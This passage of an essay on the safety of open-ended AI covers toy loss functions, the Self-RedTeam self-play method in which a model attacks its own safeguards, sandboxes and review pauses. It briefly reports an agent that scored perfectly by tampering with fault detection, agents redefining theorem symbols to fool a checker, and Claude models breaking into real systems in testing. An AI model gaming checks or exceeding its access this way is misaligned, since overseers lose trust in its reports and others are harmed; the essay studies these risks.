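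Sheth and colleagues claim that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two necessarily worsens the third. They don't prove this, and it can only be true of a system that already makes the best possible use of its resources, because a badly designed system could improve in all three.

### Two systems that fit the definition

The novelty condition rules out a forecast made once and for all, because the observer's loss keeps rising further ahead. It says much less about an observer who keeps watching and updating. Two simple loss functions show how much it leaves open:

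L₁(t, s) = s − t
L₂(t, s) = s − t/2

Both increase with s, so later products are harder to predict from a fixed history, and both decrease with t, so more history always helps. Both systems are therefore open-ended. An observer who has seen nothing has the same loss in each, since both formulas give s when t is 0. But the loss on the very next product, where s = t + 1, is always 1 in the first system and (s + 1)/2 in the second:

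| Products seen | Next product | Loss in the first system | Loss in the second system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10th | 1 | 5.5 |
| 99 | 100th | 1 | 50.5 |
| 999 | 1,000th | 1 | 500.5 |

Suppose a designer can tolerate a loss of up to 10. In the first system, they can always forecast the next ten products within that limit, so they can let it run for ten, study the results and forecast the next ten, for as long as they like. In the second, they can also forecast ten products at the start, but only five after ten products and one after 18. After 19, even the next product is too uncertain.

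Open-endedness alone therefore doesn't determine whether repeated short forecasts will be good enough. Designers could record their prediction loss on the next product throughout a run to see which system theirs resembles, although a loss that has been steady so far may still rise later. The undecidability described earlier concerns what learning will ever do, so it doesn't apply to forecasts of the next ten steps.

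A steady average loss isn't enough for safety, however. An average loss of 1 could mean 99 perfect predictions and one with a loss of 100, and the badly predicted product might be the harmful one. The loss may also leave out features that matter for safety.

The second system meets the formal learnability condition without serving its purpose. Hughes and colleagues write that a system whose products people can no longer understand would stop being open-ended for them, so people must keep up for the system to be useful as well as safe. But the condition requires only that more history helps. More history always helps in the second system, yet the observer still falls further behind with every product.

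### Does a fixed reward make learning predictable?

Sheth and colleagues contrast open-ended AI with traditional reinforcement learning, where a fixed reward at least lets an observer expect high-reward behaviour to become more common. They are right, but this expectation doesn't help much in predicting which strategies will emerge. The rewards in hide-and-seek never changed, yet nothing in them indicated that seekers would ride on boxes.

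A fixed score can also hide a failure. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) describes a version of a self-improving agent that got a perfect score by interfering with how a fault was detected instead of correcting it.

Whether an agent keeps learning after the test seems to matter more. If designers freeze a policy, they can test the same network that they will release, but if it keeps changing, each test result applies to an earlier version. Sheth and colleagues place current systems on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended ones, and many agents with a fixed reward would belong well toward the open-ended end.

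A judgement about an agent can become outdated when its surroundings change, even if the agent is frozen. People learned to beat KataGo by copying a trained opponent's strategy, although KataGo's network hadn't changed.

### Unpredictable attackers as a safety tool

Self-play can also make models safer. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present Self-RedTeam, a method in which a language model plays both sides of a zero-sum safety game. As attacker, the model rewrites requests to get past its own safeguards. As defender, it tries to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Another model judges the results.

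At a Nash equilibrium of this game, every answer is provably safe. The judge gives an unsafe answer a score of −1, a refusal 0 and any other safe answer at least 0. If one request still produced an unsafe answer at equilibrium, the attacker could always send that request and hold the defender to −1. But the defender could score 0 by refusing everything, so it would do better by changing its policy, which is impossible at an equilibrium.

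The theorem gives a bound without predicting any attacks, but the bound holds only at an equilibrium, which training may not reach, and "safe" means safe according to the judge. A model that refused everything would also satisfy the bound, so Liu and colleagues include harmless requests in training and penalise the defender for refusing them.

They tested the method on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. These are some of the results for the largest:

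| Version | Harmful answers to disguised harmful requests | Suspicious-looking but harmless requests answered | Win rate in conversation | Prompts with instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.9% | 80.4% |
| Fixed attacks and ordinary examples | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.5% | 74.6% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 95.5% | 21.0% | 69.1% |
| Self-play and ordinary examples | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1% | 74.3% |

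Self-play reduced harmful answers much more than training against fixed attacks. Adding examples of ordinary helpful answers restored the model's conversational ability but reversed some of the safety gain, and the model still followed instructions less reliably than before. All four versions scored 78.9 per cent on a broad test of knowledge.

The loss of general ability doesn't seem to come from the changing opponent. A model trained against fixed attacks without the ordinary examples did about as badly. It had a win rate of 22.5 per cent and followed 68.5 per cent of prompts. The private reasoning that Liu and colleagues required before each answer may be partly responsible. When they left it out, the self-play model followed 79.9 per cent of prompts. But without private reasoning, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered only 52.8 per cent of the suspicious-looking harmless requests,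 down from 98.4 per cent.

Unpredictability was useful here. An attacker trained against a fixed defender came to use one tactic in 86.3 per cent of its attacks, while the self-play attacker used no single tactic in more than 29.8 per cent. Its unexpected attacks were also fairly safe, because they became training examples and not actions in the world. However, both roles share a network, so the released model has also practised writing attacks. The results also fall well short of the theorem. An automated attacker that spreads its requests over several turns still succeeded in 66 per cent of cases against the largest model, compared with 76 per cent before training.

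### How much freedom, and when?

One option is to let a system explore freely inside a bounded domain. Sheth and colleagues accept more freedom in games and art than in robotics or medicine, and recommend sandboxes, which cut a system off from the outside world, while oversight methods mature. Hughes and colleagues explain how bounds also limit discovery. The rules of Go made AlphaGo's search manageable, but the program can't combine ideas from different sciences, and both AdA and POET are limited by the worlds they train in. A sandbox also contains actions better than ideas, because a dangerous design escapes once somebody reads and uses it. Bounded domains are most attractive where people can check a product before relying on it, as with a mathematical proof. The checker needs care too, as shown by the agents that redefined the symbols in their theorems. Researchers could estimate how much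 a limit reduces discovery by running the selective-discovery benchmark described earlier.

Designers could instead give the system more freedom in stages, widening its domain as evidence accumulates. Ecoffet and colleagues favour studying control in low-stakes systems before it becomes critical, and Sheth and colleagues want tighter limits on exploration in high-stakes fields until safeguards are ready. This approach is slower, and evidence from a narrow stage may not hold in a wider one, as happened with the simplest versions of hide-and-seek.

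Hughes and colleagues prefer to develop safety and open-endedness "in tandem", because the right safeguards may depend on how the system works. Their disagreement with Sheth and colleagues is smaller than it seems. Sheth and colleagues write at one point that the risks must be addressed before further development, but they also tell critics that they don't want to constrain development broadly, and their subtitle mentions only deployment. Limiting only deployment would restrict researchers less, but it wouldn't prevent harm during testing, when Claude models have broken into real computer systems.

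The third option is to pause regularly for review. Sheth and colleagues suggest that people could decide which products the system may build on, much as the fox breeders did, and *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* calls for independent evaluation as well as human oversight. Anthropic and OpenAI have both paused some training in response to problems. Pauses slow the system down. If it makes ten products between reviews and each review takes as long as making five, it is idle for a third of the time.

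Reviews also become harder as systems improve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that reviewers often have to judge long texts or computer code that have no single right answer, and that agents now carry out many steps without direct human involvement. Regular reviews can work for a system that resembles the first of the two loss functions, as long as the reviewers keep up. If the system resembles the second, eventually no interval between reviews is short enough, and designers would have to stop the system, accept worse forecasts, or prevent its products from acting on anything until a person approves them.
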